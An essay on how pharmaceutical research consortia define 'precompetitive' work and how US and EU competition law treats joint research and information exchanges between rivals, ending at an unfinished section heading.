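# How drug research consortia drew and enforced the line between shared and competitive research, and what AI labs could adopt

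## Why rival drug companies share research, and the law that applies

Drug research consortia are standing organisations or contracts through which several pharmaceutical companies, often with public bodies, run joint projects. The companies sell competing medicines, race to develop new ones and keep most of their research secret, but since the 1990s they have also pooled money, data and laboratory methods to work on selected problems. The industry calls this work "precompetitive", meaning that rivals treat it as safe to share because they think it gives no single firm an advantage. US antitrust law does not recognise the category, so a project with that label can still be illegal.

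*Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) dates the first prominent consortia of this type to the US computer industry of the 1980s. By 2010 there were fifty significant ones in drugs and biotechnology, according to a survey the paper cites. Contreras and Vertinsky are both law professors, and Contreras was also legal counsel to two of the drug consortia they describe, so part of their account is an insider's. AI companies that want to do safety research together face a similar problem under the same competition law.

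### From target to approved drug

Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that plays some part in a disease. NCATS's *Understand The R&D Process*, a guide from a branch of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes discovery as the search for drugs that affect a "validated" target, roughly one with good evidence that acting on it will change the disease. Chemists then look for a chemical compound that acts on the target. *Step 1*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs may be sold in the United States, puts the number of possible candidates at this stage in the thousands. Only a few still look promising after early tests, and researchers then work out how the body absorbs and excretes them, what dose to give, what side effects appear and how they compare with similar drugs.

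The next stage is preclinical research, the laboratory and animal testing required before any person takes the drug. Its main purpose is to find out whether the drug is toxic, meaning that it could cause serious harm. According to the FDA's *Step 2*, these studies are usually not very large, but they must give detailed information on doses and toxic levels. If the results are acceptable, the company moves to clinical trials in people, normally starting with small groups and ending with large comparisons against a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA's *The Drug Development Process* lists two further stages. The agency's reviewers examine all the submitted data and approve or refuse the drug, and safety monitoring continues once it is on the market.

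Firms compete at nearly every point on this path. They compete over which targets to pursue and who finds a good compound first. They also compete on timing, which is why a company guards its pipeline, the products it has in development with their order and dates. A head start matters because a firm that begins late must go through the same years of testing and review. Finally, they compete on price and marketing. US authorities accept that competition can suffer long before there is anything to sell, and they use the term "R&D market" for the competition between firms to develop a product that may not yet exist.

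Some knowledge helps companies develop drugs but isn't part of what they compete to sell. For example, a test that detects early kidney damage in rats is useful for every compound in every company, but nobody buys a medicine because its maker had a good kidney test. A firm with a better test than its rivals would still have an advantage, because it could drop bad compounds sooner and save money. The case for sharing therefore needs a further reason, which in practice has usually been the limits of what one firm can do alone.

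### Problems too large for one firm

In March 2006 the FDA and the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit organisation in Arizona, announced the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. The FDA's announcement, *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Drug Discovery Online, 2006), said that companies' in-house safety tests were of limited value to the regulator because no independent party had validated them. Eight drug companies therefore agreed to disclose the details of their methods and try out one another's. C-Path would collect and summarise the results for the FDA, which would base guidance on the methods it found reliable. A company benefits much more from a test the regulator will rely on, even if rivals can use it too, than from a private test without that acceptance.

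Rival companies also share research because each has too little data on its own. A biomarker is a measurable sign in the body, such as a protein level, that indicates disease, drug effect or injury. To show that a biomarker tracks kidney injury in general, not just the injury one chemical causes, researchers need results from a range of compounds that harm kidneys and a range that do not. A single company has only the compounds it has made or bought.

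Rare reactions in patients are an even harder case. Contreras and Vertinsky report that 28 drugs left the US market for safety reasons between 1976 and 2007, some because of serious reactions that clinical trials had not fully revealed. Trials can miss rare reactions because they include too few people. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and its maker tests it on 3,000 people. The chance of seeing no cases is about 74%. If 200,000 people then take the drug, about 20 will have the reaction.

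Many such reactions probably depend on a patient's genes. To find the gene, researchers compare the DNA of people who had the reaction with that of people who did not. Twenty cases are a weak basis for that comparison, and nobody can collect them all because they turn up sporadically around the world, doctors often miss or misdiagnose them, and hospitals do not report them uniformly. Several chemically related drugs from different makers may cause the same reaction, so the cases a geneticist would want to combine may be held by competing companies. For these reasons, six drug firms launched the International Serious Adverse Events Consortium in 2007, with the FDA as an adviser.

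Drug companies joined the SNP Consortium for a different reason. They worried that other people would patent useful genetic markers first, and that every company would then need permission to use them. These markers, called single nucleotide polymorphisms or SNPs, are places where one letter of the DNA sequence differs between people. They occur about once every 300 to 1,000 letters along the genome, so a map of them helps researchers find genes involved in disease. A large drug company could perhaps have paid for its own map. Instead, in 1999 ten companies, which reportedly put in $3 million each, joined the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, in a two-year, $45 million project to publish a map that anyone could use. Members got no early access to the results. The project aimed to find up to 300,000 SNPs, and by 2001 researchers had located 1.4 million, partly because the publicly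 funded Human Genome Project supplied more data than expected.

The rising cost of developing new drugs gave companies good reason to stop paying separately for the same groundwork. Contreras and Vertinsky cite an estimate that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending roughly halved every nine years between 1950 and 2010.

The best-known consortia, in order of founding, are:

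- SNP Consortium (1999): a free public map of single-letter differences in human DNA.
- Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (2006): independent checking of companies' laboratory safety tests, so that regulators can rely on them.
- Biomarkers Consortium (2006): the discovery and validation of biomarkers, under the management of the Foundation for the NIH.
- International Serious Adverse Events Consortium, or iSAEC (2007): genetic variants that raise the risk of serious drug reactions.
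- Pistoia Alliance (2008): common data standards and tools for research and development.
- Innovative Medicines Initiative (2008): joint research projects to speed up drug development, with funding from the European Union and in-kind contributions from the European drug industry.
- IQ Consortium (2010): pooled data sets and agreed scientific positions on drug development and quality.
- TransCelerate (2012): simpler and more uniform ways of running clinical trials.

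The IQ Consortium's *Vision & Mission* describes the group's purpose as building data sets with greater scope than any one member could manage, which would fit most of the other consortia too. The Pistoia Alliance, which AstraZeneca, GSK, Novartis and Pfizer set up and which now has more than 200 members, also promises that its projects do not require anyone to share competitive data. Competition law is the main reason a consortium has to make and keep that promise.

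### What competition law forbids

In the United States, the central rule is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, and up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for plain cartels, but private parties harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses.

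Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw much ordinary business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, gives the example of two people forming a partnership, which in some sense restrains trade because they stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

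Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn them without studying their actual effects. The FTC lists agreements to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. These so reliably raise prices or cut output that studying each one in detail would be wasted effort. If two drug companies agreed that one would sell only in the eastern states and the other only in the western states, they could not defend the agreement by showing that their prices were fair.

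Nearly everything else falls under the rule of reason, the test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The FTC describes the test as flexible and asks what kind of agreement the firms have made, what damage it might do, and whether they need it to get the benefits they promise. Joint research is normally judged this way, and a 1984 federal statute guarantees that treatment for qualifying research ventures. Working together can let firms split the cost of expensive work, combine skills and sometimes do research that none could have done alone. But when five companies merge their efforts on a problem, they make fewer independent attempts, and one of the abandoned attempts might have been the one that worked. In the worst case, the members agree not to develop anything that would threaten one another's existing products.

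The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by associations of firms and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement with an anticompetitive object, such as price fixing, is unlawful without proof of its effects, which roughly matches the American per se rule. The article's examples include price fixing, market sharing and limits on "technical development", so it covers a pact to hold back research. A separate paragraph of the article deals with offsetting benefits.

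### How an exchange of information can do harm

Rivals can get into legal trouble even if they agree on nothing improper, and for research consortia this is probably the most important point in this area of law. Suppose two companies are developing drugs for the same disease. At a meeting on liver toxicity, a scientist from one of them mentions that her firm has stopped its main programme. Nobody has made a deal, but the other company now knows it is no longer racing a rival. It can trim its budget or put off an expensive trial, and patients may wait longer for a treatment.

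Courts worked out the principle in cases about simpler products than drugs, which a US government note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010) reviews. In the Container Corporation case of 1969, makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted. The Supreme Court found no agreement to stick to any price, but it held the exchange unlawful because it had stabilised prices in a concentrated industry with interchangeable products. In the Maple Flooring case of 1925, the Court had allowed an exchange between flooring makers because they shared only aggregated figures on past sales and made them public. In a 1978 case about gypsum, the Court said that exchanging price information is not automatically illegal, so the details of each exchange matter.

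Those details include how recent the information is, how concentrated the industry is, whether the data pass through an intermediary, and what safeguards limit each firm's view of the others. The subject matter counts too. These Supreme Court cases concern prices, so they apply to laboratory results only by analogy. But the US note lists new product development as a risky topic, alongside prices, output and major costs, and new product development is most of what a drug company's research staff know about. Lawyers use the term "competitively sensitive information" for anything that could help rivals coordinate or stop competing.

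European authorities reason similarly. An OECD document of 2026, which draws on the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, describes how exchanges of information let firms form matching expectations and so reach a common understanding without an express agreement. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, a law firm's guide to those guidelines, explains that the Commission goes further and presumes that a company takes account of sensitive information it receives from a competitor. An employee who only listens can therefore create a legal problem for their company.

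American firms have had less official help with these judgements since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had included safe harbours, which were conditions under which the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a project. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) still described the update as in progress in July. The Sherman Act and the court decisions under it did not change.

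Scientists from rival drug companies have to discuss their research in enough detail to make progress without revealing their companies' plans. This is difficult because useful data often comes with sensitive information. To find out whether a protein in urine signals kidney injury, for example, a toxicologist has to tell people from other companies what compound the rats received, at what dose, and what happened to their kidneys. Those details can reveal that her company has a candidate drug, which disease it is for, and that it has safety problems. But if she leaves out too much, the others cannot check the result.

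## What "precompetitive" has been taken to mean

Whether the toxicologist's kidney test project was precompetitive would depend on whose definition she used. Contreras and Vertinsky searched industry publications and government policy papers, attended conferences on the subject, and found that the word was widely used but had no generally accepted meaning. Most people applied it to work that competitors do together and that helps the whole industry, but they disagreed about the rest of the definition.

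### Who defined it, and how

Most of the definitions come from a short period around 2010, when companies and US health agencies were promoting this kind of research. The main ones are:

- Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug-review centre (2010): research that commercial competitors do together to improve the tools and techniques of drug development, and "not on development of a specific product".
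- John Wagner of the drug company Merck, with colleagues (2010): "competitors sharing early stages of research that benefit all".
- The Pistoia Alliance: collecting and sharing data that are essential to innovation but "provide little competitive advantage".
- Chris Waller, in a slide presentation (2010): standards, data or processes that are common across an industry and whose use gives "no competitive advantage relative to peers".
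- The glossary of the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010), which reports on a workshop held that February: collaboration among competitors on goals that a group can reach more effectively and that could benefit everyone.
- Liza Vertinsky, in an article of her own (2015): early-stage research whose results "at least purportedly" give nobody a competitive advantage when firms share them.

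Raymond Woosley, then president of C-Path, described precompetitive work by its purpose in a set of slides, *Precompetitive Models* (Woosley, 2010). The aim was for the companies that use testing methods and the FDA, whose acceptance the methods need, to agree on which methods are "qualified for use".

Wagner told the Institute of Medicine's February workshop that his wording comes from Steven Weber's 2004 book on open-source software. Another speaker, the consultant Jill Altshuler, pointed out that many companies have built successful businesses on free software such as Linux. But drug companies' early research includes the compounds they will later patent and sell, so whether research is early is a poor guide to what they can safely share.

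The same workshop included a disagreement over whether one collaboration was precompetitive. Merck and AstraZeneca had agreed to test a combination of two experimental cancer drugs, one from each company, when Merck's drug had been given to only about 100 people. This was early research by competitors, and Altshuler included it in her classification of precompetitive collaborations. But Pearl Huang, the Merck vice president who had put the deal together, said she did not see it as precompetitive at all, because success would give the two companies "a huge competitive advantage".

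### What each definition turns on

Contreras and Vertinsky sort definitions of "precompetitive" by whether they emphasise the type of activity or data, the rules on access to results, or the people who take part. Woodcock's article has elements of all three.

Companies tend to prefer definitions based on activity or data. Speakers at the February workshop named data standards, biomarkers, toxicity information, disease models, clinical methods and even contract language as things that rivals could share. They mostly agreed that candidate compounds and new chemistry were off limits. For data between these extremes, distance from a product seems to matter more than type. Thinh Nguyen, a lawyer at the nonprofit Science Commons, said most companies would not regard toxicity data or basic information on targets as competitive, particularly if they were far from identifying an active drug. This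 leaves room for dispute over drug targets, for example. Companies compete hard to find them, but Geoff Ginsburg of Duke University listed them among the candidates for sharing at a second workshop in July 2010, which the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011) summarises.

US health agencies put more weight on access. Woodcock wrote that the results of precompetitive research should be public and open to scientific scrutiny, unlike ordinary commercial findings. Contreras and Vertinsky think this emphasis probably comes from the Human Genome Project, which required its laboratories to release DNA sequences within 24 hours. In its 2014 policy on genomic data, the NIH declared basic sequences and conclusions drawn directly from them precompetitive, and said they should remain freely available without a licence.

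The participants matter because a project that includes a university or a government agency looks less like a private deal. But academics mean something different by "precompetitive", as Neal Cohen of the University of California, San Francisco told the Institute of Medicine's July workshop. Nguyen had explained the difference in February. Academics compete for grants and discoveries until they publish, and afterwards their data are "postcompetitive". A company often wants to keep its findings private until it has filed for patents. So a professor may guard new data that a company would be willing to pool, and then want to publish before the company is ready.

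Now suppose that some drug companies want to validate a test that detects kidney injury from a protein in rats' urine. Whether the project counts as precompetitive depends on the definition and on how they run it:

| Version of the project | By activity or data | By access to results | By who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight companies and a university publish the method and results but not the compounds' identities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
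| The same group keeps everything to itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same group publishes everything, including which experimental compounds harmed the kidneys | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two companies develop the test privately | Yes | No | Doubtful |

The third version is awkward for anyone who relies on openness, because it would show every competitor which of the companies' candidates are in trouble. The second resembles what C-Path does. Its members agree that the data on which they reach consensus will become public, but C-Path lets companies limit disclosure at first. Under a strict access rule, such a project would not be precompetitive until the data were published.

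Waller's definition has its own problem, because a good kidney test gives a company an advantage only until its rivals have the test too. Almost anything, including a compound, qualifies if the definition is applied after sharing, but many useful tools fail if it is applied before. The Biomarkers Consortium, which in 2010 was planning a kidney toxicity project with C-Path, used a rule that was easier to apply. It would not validate biomarkers in areas that directly overlapped with compounds a specific company was developing.

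### One firm's tool is another firm's product

All these definitions take the point of view of drug companies. Contreras and Vertinsky observe that many of the tools drug companies regard as general inputs are "the object of intense competition" among the firms that make them. For example, a drug company uses a kidney test to choose between compounds, but a diagnostics company may sell that test.

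Marcia Eisenberg, a senior vice president at LabCorp, one of the two large US diagnostics companies, said at the July workshop that such companies often use the same technologies, so their procedures are what distinguish them. She said they would find it hard to be fully open about their assays (laboratory tests) "because this is how we're competitive", but could more easily share quality systems and standards for reporting problems. Eisenberg personally saw no harm in sharing much of the information in LabCorp's operating procedures, but expected its legal and compliance staff to disagree.

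Software raises the same issue. Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly told the Institute of Medicine's July workshop that releasing in-house software tools would bring "no competitive disadvantage to us". That is probably true of a company that earns its money from medicines, but a firm that sells research software could lose customers. Such firms may also have little say in where the line is drawn. In 2010 the Pistoia Alliance, which was developing common standards for research software and data, let software vendors and academics take part but gave votes only to drug and biotechnology companies.

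A tool-maker's loss doesn't make a project harmful. If eight drug companies publish a good kidney test, researchers everywhere get it free, and sellers of similar tests have to improve theirs or cut their prices. An agreement among the eight to use no other test would be more worrying, because a company with a better one might then have no buyers. The objection shows that "no competitive advantage" is incomplete until somebody specifies which companies and which market it refers to.

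### A boundary that companies choose

Some people in the industry do not think the boundary is fixed. Contreras and Vertinsky quote several experts who wrote in 2013 that consortia let their members "redefine the precompetitive space", and they describe this view as treating the boundary as something the industry chooses.

Pfizer's representatives at the two workshops took a similar view. Aidan Power, who ran its molecular medicine group, said that basic biology, biomarkers and even patients' responses to drugs could be precompetitive. He thought that even chemistry and product quality, which Pfizer would have considered firmly competitive a few years earlier, might open up. His colleague Bryn Williams-Jones said that "Precompetitive is not what you've got, but what you do with it," arguing that companies read the same papers and have the same public data, so their advantage has to come from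 how they use them.

The Innovative Medicines Initiative turned this idea into a procedure. Staff from different companies write the research topics together and settle questions such as patent rights among themselves. Academic groups then apply to work on the topics. In effect, a topic is precompetitive if enough companies are willing to propose it. Martin Yuille, a speaker at the July workshop, called this procedure an operational way of defining the boundary.

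Companies can misjudge what they would lose by sharing. Gregory Curt, an AstraZeneca executive, recalled that when Merck published the structure of the protein its HIV drug targeted, many people at Merck thought they were giving away "the keys to the kingdom". According to Curt, publication advanced the field and had no other effect on Merck's HIV programme. This is one anecdote from a supporter of sharing, but it suggests that a company's first instinct about secrecy isn't reliable.

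Companies can move the line by agreement, but only so far. Eck suggested that everything before clinical proof of concept, the first good evidence that a drug works in patients, could count as precompetitive. Others at the workshop wanted to include the proof-of-concept trials themselves, as an initiative called Arch2POCM proposed. Eck pointed out that if such a trial succeeded, the drug would immediately become generic, and nobody would pay for the large final trials.

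### No standing in antitrust law

A company can't use any of these definitions to determine whether its project is legal. In 2016 Contreras and Vertinsky reported that, as far as they could determine, no US antitrust statute, regulation, agency guidance, settlement or court decision had recognised precompetitive activity or tried to define it. They argued that companies and health agencies nevertheless increasingly behaved as if the label gave them a safe harbour.

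They think this belief misleads companies. It may encourage them to join early-stage projects that reduce competition, because nothing is on sale yet, and discourage them from joining later-stage projects that would increase competition, because those look too commercial. They want companies and officials to examine each project under the rule of reason, whatever its stage, instead of relying on the label.

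The legal part of this argument is strong. In 1996, for example, the FTC intervened in the merger of the drug companies Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz partly because of gene therapy, a field in which the FDA had not yet approved any product. The FTC required the merged company to license important patents to a competitor. The case shows that antitrust law can apply before any product is on the market. It doesn't show that the FTC would have challenged a consortium, because a merger is a much bigger step than a shared laboratory test.

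More fundamentally, the industry's definitions mostly depend on whether sharing would make a company lose its advantage over the others in the group, whereas the antitrust test is whether it would harm competition, and so the people who buy the product. The two tests can give opposite results. A price-fixing agreement benefits every member and gives none of them an advantage over the rest, but it is per se illegal. Learning that a rival has stopped its programme can likewise benefit the companies and hurt patients.

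There is less evidence that the label misleads companies in practice. Contreras and Vertinsky illustrate the two errors with hypothetical cases, and some of the best-known consortia did not rely on the label alone. The SNP Consortium used its precompetitive character to ease antitrust worries, but it also notified the authorities of its membership and banned members from exchanging competitive information. In Bioprocess Online's *The Rise Of Precompetitive Collaboration*, Garry Neil of TransCelerate said that his group had strong antitrust counsel, and the lawyer Chad Landmon called antitrust "a particular concern" for such projects. The people most at risk are probably those in smaller or less formal collaborations who use the label without legal advice.

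A similar phrase once had a legal definition in subsidy law. The World Trade Organization's 1995 subsidies agreement defined "pre-competitive development activity" as turning the findings of industrial research into a plan or design for a new product, up to a first prototype unfit for commercial use. The European Union's 1996 rules on state aid for research defined it very similarly. Both dealt with how much of a company's research costs a government could pay, and the WTO agreement allowed up to half for this kind of work. Neither dealt with what rivals could do together, so a project could qualify for a subsidy and still break competition law. The meaning also differs from Woodcock's definition, which excludes designing a prototype of a particular product. The WTO provision lapsed at the end of 1999, and the EU later replaced the term with "experimental development".

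### The case for keeping the word vague

Although Contreras and Vertinsky would have companies go straight to the legal analysis, a loose word like "precompetitive" lets scientists and managers from rival companies start talking about a joint project before anyone can say exactly what it will involve. That stage can be long; Power said that the Biomarkers Consortium and iSAEC each took at least 18 months to get going.

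A strict definition would also go out of date, as Pfizer's change of mind about chemistry suggests. And it might not clarify the legal position, because the rule of reason depends on the facts of each project, such as who is in it, how many competitors remain outside and what the members tell each other.

A clear line between shared and competitive research can also exclude valuable work. Christopher Beecher of the University of Michigan told the Institute of Medicine's July workshop about a consortium he had set up to identify the small molecules in human blood plasma. In an earlier study of prostate cancer, his team had tracked about 1,200 of these molecules and could identify only 37% of them. Pfizer, Bristol-Myers Squibb and three other companies paid for the new project. To limit patent disputes, the organisers took legal advice and decided to study only normal plasma, leaving out samples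 from people with diseases. The project went ahead, but Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, objected that this would be a serious barrier to progress and asked what the group would do when it wanted to study disease.

The word "precompetitive" is vague but seems worth keeping for opening a discussion, as long as the members then write down what they will share and have a lawyer check it. The danger is in letting them extend its meaning case by case without outside review. Companies decide whether a new area is precompetitive mainly by asking what they themselves would lose. Nobody has to ask whether patients would end up with fewer competing drugs, which is the first question a competition authority would ask.

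## Testing a project against US and EU competition law

The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), issued by the FTC and the Department of Justice, give the fullest official account of how US authorities assess joint projects between competitors. The guidelines are no longer in force, but they still explain the rule of reason well, and Contreras and Vertinsky based much of their own test for drug consortia on them.

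### The American test

The agencies first check whether the companies are actually combining their work. In one of their examples, two of the only three makers of carburettors agree that one will design carburettors for even-numbered model years and the other for odd-numbered years. This saves some design costs, but the companies combine nothing, and car makers have two suppliers each year instead of three. The agencies would probably treat the agreement as per se illegal. They would probably treat two drug companies the same way if they divided diseases between them and did no joint laboratory work, even if the companies called it a research partnership.

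Contreras and Vertinsky think that genuine drug research consortia will almost always get past this stage to the rule of reason. The analysis then goes roughly as follows:

1. Define the markets for products and for research that the project could affect.
2. Count the independent rivals that could do similar research.
3. Ask whether members will cut back their own research.
4. Examine what members will learn about one another's business.
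5. If harm looks likely, weigh it against the benefits, and check that the project needs its restrictions to achieve them.

If the agencies find no likely harm in steps 1 to 4, they end their review, and the members don't have to prove that the project has benefits.

### Defining the markets

Contreras and Vertinsky cite a 2003 survey of how the FTC has defined markets for drugs already being sold. The FTC considered whether drugs treat the same condition and act on the body in the same way, along with details such as the form of the dose, how often patients take it and whether they need a prescription. These details matter because a company with a small share of a broad market can dominate a narrow one.

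Authorities also consider the members' other products. If two companies develop a flu vaccine together and one agrees to limit sales of a painkiller that competes with the other's, an authority would examine the markets for both painkillers and flu vaccines.

An R&D market consists of the research aimed at a particular new or improved product and any close substitutes for that research. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies defined such a market only when they could link the ability to do the research to specific firms, for example because those firms had specialised assets.

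The 1996 gene therapy case, over the merger of Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz, shows what an authority can examine when there are no sales or market shares to measure. Both companies held US patents that were critical to developing gene therapy, and they had been competing to develop the field. The FTC feared that the merged company, Novartis, would refuse to license its patents, holding back other companies' research and later leaving patients with fewer treatments. The companies settled the case with a licence to Rhône-Poulenc, one of Novartis's main competitors. More than twenty years later, in August 2017, the FDA approved a Novartis treatment that it called the first gene therapy available in the United States.

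The Justice Department had used similar reasoning in 1993, when the German company ZF Friedrichshafen tried to buy General Motors' transmission division. The two businesses sold competing transmissions for only a few types of vehicle, but the department thought ZF would reduce its overall research on transmissions after the purchase. The companies abandoned the deal.

Most disputes over R&D markets have been about mergers, and antitrust officials disagree about how far the law should go in this area, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat a consortium. The FTC's worry about Novartis also depended on patents that could block everyone else. A consortium that publishes its results and claims no patents on them would avoid that problem.

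### Counting rivals, and the old safe harbours

The 2000 guidelines contained two safe harbours, which the agencies called "safety zones". One covered collaborations of any kind. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a project if its members and the joint venture together held no more than 20% of each market the project might affect. For example, two companies with 6% each and a joint venture with 3% would qualify, with a total of 15%. Adding a third company with 6% would bring the total to 21%, which is over the limit.

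The other safe harbour covered research collaborations if at least three independently controlled research efforts outside the collaboration had the specialised assets and the incentive to do closely similar work. To decide whether outside research was similar enough, the agencies looked at its scale, timing and funding, and its access to patents and skilled staff. They also looked at whether it could lead to a product on the market, so a university laboratory with a promising idea but no way to develop it into a finished drug might not count.

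The agencies' separate guidelines on licensing intellectual property have a safe harbour for research that requires four or more independent entities besides the parties to the licence. The 2000 guidelines required three for a research collaboration. Contreras and Vertinsky require three outside rivals in their general discussion but four in one of their worked examples.

These safe harbours gave most drug consortia little protection. Contreras and Vertinsky point out that the industry is concentrated and drug discovery is specialised, so a consortium often includes most or all of the companies that could pursue a particular drug. Suppose nine companies have the patents, staff and money to work on a disease. A joint venture between two of them easily qualifies because seven remain outside it, but a consortium of seven does not because only two remain. Yet it may take all seven to collect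 enough patients or compounds for a reliable result.

If a project fell outside a safe harbour, its members had to go through the rest of the analysis, but that did not make the project suspect. The agencies wrote that many such projects were good for competition or made no difference to it.

### Members' own research and what they tell each other

The agencies' main concern about joint research is that members will slow or cut back their work, either in the joint project or in their own laboratories. Members are more likely to do this when they already sell a profitable product that the new research might make obsolete. The harm is also likely to be greater when regulatory approval prevents late starters from catching up, as it does for every new drug.

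Members are more likely to keep competing if the agreement lets them do rival research outside the project, lets them keep the assets they need for it, and binds them for only a few years. If an agreement ends all competition between its members in a market and lasts ten years or more, the agencies may analyse it as a merger.

The agencies thought companies might find it hard to collude over research, because they mostly do it in secret and can't easily check whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow its research. Collusion is therefore less of a concern in a project that only pools tissue samples than in one whose members regularly report on their own drug programmes, since those reports would let members check on each other.

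The FTC and DOJ worried more about companies exchanging current and future plans than information about past events, and more about individual companies' data than combined figures. In the kidney test project, the companies could reduce the risk by using compounds already on sale or abandoned years ago, since the results would then reveal little about their current pipelines. They could also keep marketing staff out of the project, as the agencies suggested.

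A 1996 policy on health care, which the Justice Department withdrew in 2023, contained a separate safe harbour for exchanges of information. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, lists its conditions. A third party had to manage the collection, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. It also had to be impossible to work out an individual company's figures. Companies in many industries used these rules, but the rules suit surveys of prices or costs better than laboratory research, because an average across five companies would be of little use in checking a kidney test.

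### Weighing the benefits

If a project looks likely to harm competition, its members have to show what benefits it will bring. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies counted only benefits that they could verify and that the members could not achieve through practical and significantly less restrictive means. The greater the likely harm, the more benefit they required. They also gave less weight to benefits that would arrive late, because these are harder to predict. This is a disadvantage for drug research, which can take many years to help patients.

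US courts may not count safety as a benefit in its own right. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing benefits unrelated to competition against harm to competition. Drug consortia can usually avoid the problem because a better safety test also helps companies bring better drugs to market sooner, which counts as a benefit under antitrust law. They should defend a restriction on those grounds, since a court may not excuse it merely because it protects patients.

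### The notification Act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets American companies reduce the financial risk of joint research. Congress passed the original version in 1984, when companies complained that aggressive antitrust enforcement might deter joint research and many Americans worried about competition from Japan. Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993 and to the development of technical standards in 2004. Courts judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason whether or not the ventures notify anyone.

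Members get a further protection if they notify the Attorney General and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. The notice names the members and describes the venture's aims, and the government publishes a version of it. After that, a private party that wins a lawsuit over the venture can recover only its actual damages plus legal costs, instead of three times its damages plus costs.

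The government can still sue members who file the notice, and a court can still stop the project. The limit on damages applies only to conduct that the notice covers. The Act also does not protect members who exchange prices or divide markets, unless the venture reasonably requires it. Contreras and Vertinsky think that most drug consortia could qualify under the Act. Filing costs little compared with the possible damages, so members usually have little reason not to file unless they want to keep the venture secret.

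### Four hypothetical projects

Contreras and Vertinsky invented four projects to show that the stage of research does not determine whether a collaboration is legal.

| Project | Members | Main terms | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's biomarkers | Six companies with over 90% of private US research spending | Ten years; results free to everyone | Significant risk, but might pass |
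| Rare lung cancer | Three companies with 75% of industry research spending | Pool data from failed drugs and narrow the approaches; results stay private | Would probably cause concern |
| Influenza in children | Two companies with 55% of the market for treating one strain | Joint venture develops and sells a drug; closed to others | Probably good for competition |
| Alzheimer's disease | Six companies with 65% of private research spending | Open to anyone who shares data and patents; results for members only; no end date | Might harm competition despite being open |

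In the Parkinson's example, there is no effective treatment on the market and few companies remain outside the consortium. Contreras and Vertinsky assume that one aim is to move all Parkinson's research into the consortium, so they expect members to cut back their own. But the agreement they describe covers only biomarkers, which each member could use in its own drug programme. If members did that, the consortium might well lead to more competing drugs. The result therefore depends heavily on whether members keep their separate programmes, and the contract should make clear that they are free to. Contreras and Vertinsky also suggest that members offer licences to any patents that would block outsiders.

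The lung cancer project is much harder to defend. The three companies have left out two smaller rivals, the only other companies doing this research, which is one fewer rival than the old safe harbour required. The members plan to use the pooled data to pursue fewer approaches, and Contreras and Vertinsky do not accept private cost savings as a sufficient justification. There is a good case for sharing the data from failed drugs, because patients shouldn't have to take part in trials of something that another company already knows doesn't work. However, the companies could get most of that benefit by publishing the data and then choosing their approaches separately.

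The influenza project is the closest to a commercial product, but Contreras and Vertinsky consider it the least worrying. A competitor, Firm C, has the only drug approved for children with this strain of flu, and it has refused to discuss licences with either company. Neither company has any share of the children's market, so a successful joint product would give families a choice. For the same reason, Contreras and Vertinsky say the agencies would be unlikely to investigate.

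This last point seems too strong. The 20% limit applied to every market that a project might affect, and the two companies have 55% of the overall market for flu treatment. They also plan to share confidential research and license their flu patents exclusively to the joint venture, which could weaken competition between their existing drugs. The favourable conclusion is more convincing if the agreement limits the shared data and the licences to the children's drug.

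The Alzheimer's project is open to everyone, but its terms may keep small companies out. To join, they have to give the other members their relevant research results and free use of their patents, which may be the only valuable things they own. If they refuse, they can't use a large pool of data that their competitors have. Four of the six founders also sell drugs that relieve symptoms, and a cure would reduce those sales.

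Recruitment could also cause a problem for the Alzheimer's group, which might have plenty of outside rivals when it starts and hardly any once they have joined. The agencies assess a collaboration at the time it might do harm, which can be years after it began. In their example, 25 banks set up a cash machine network and each promised not to join any other. Ten years later the network had 900 banks and 60% of the machines in one area, and the promise needed a new assessment. Since the Alzheimer's group has no end date and can dissolve only if every member agrees, somebody should be responsible for repeating the analysis as it grows.

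### US guidance since 2024

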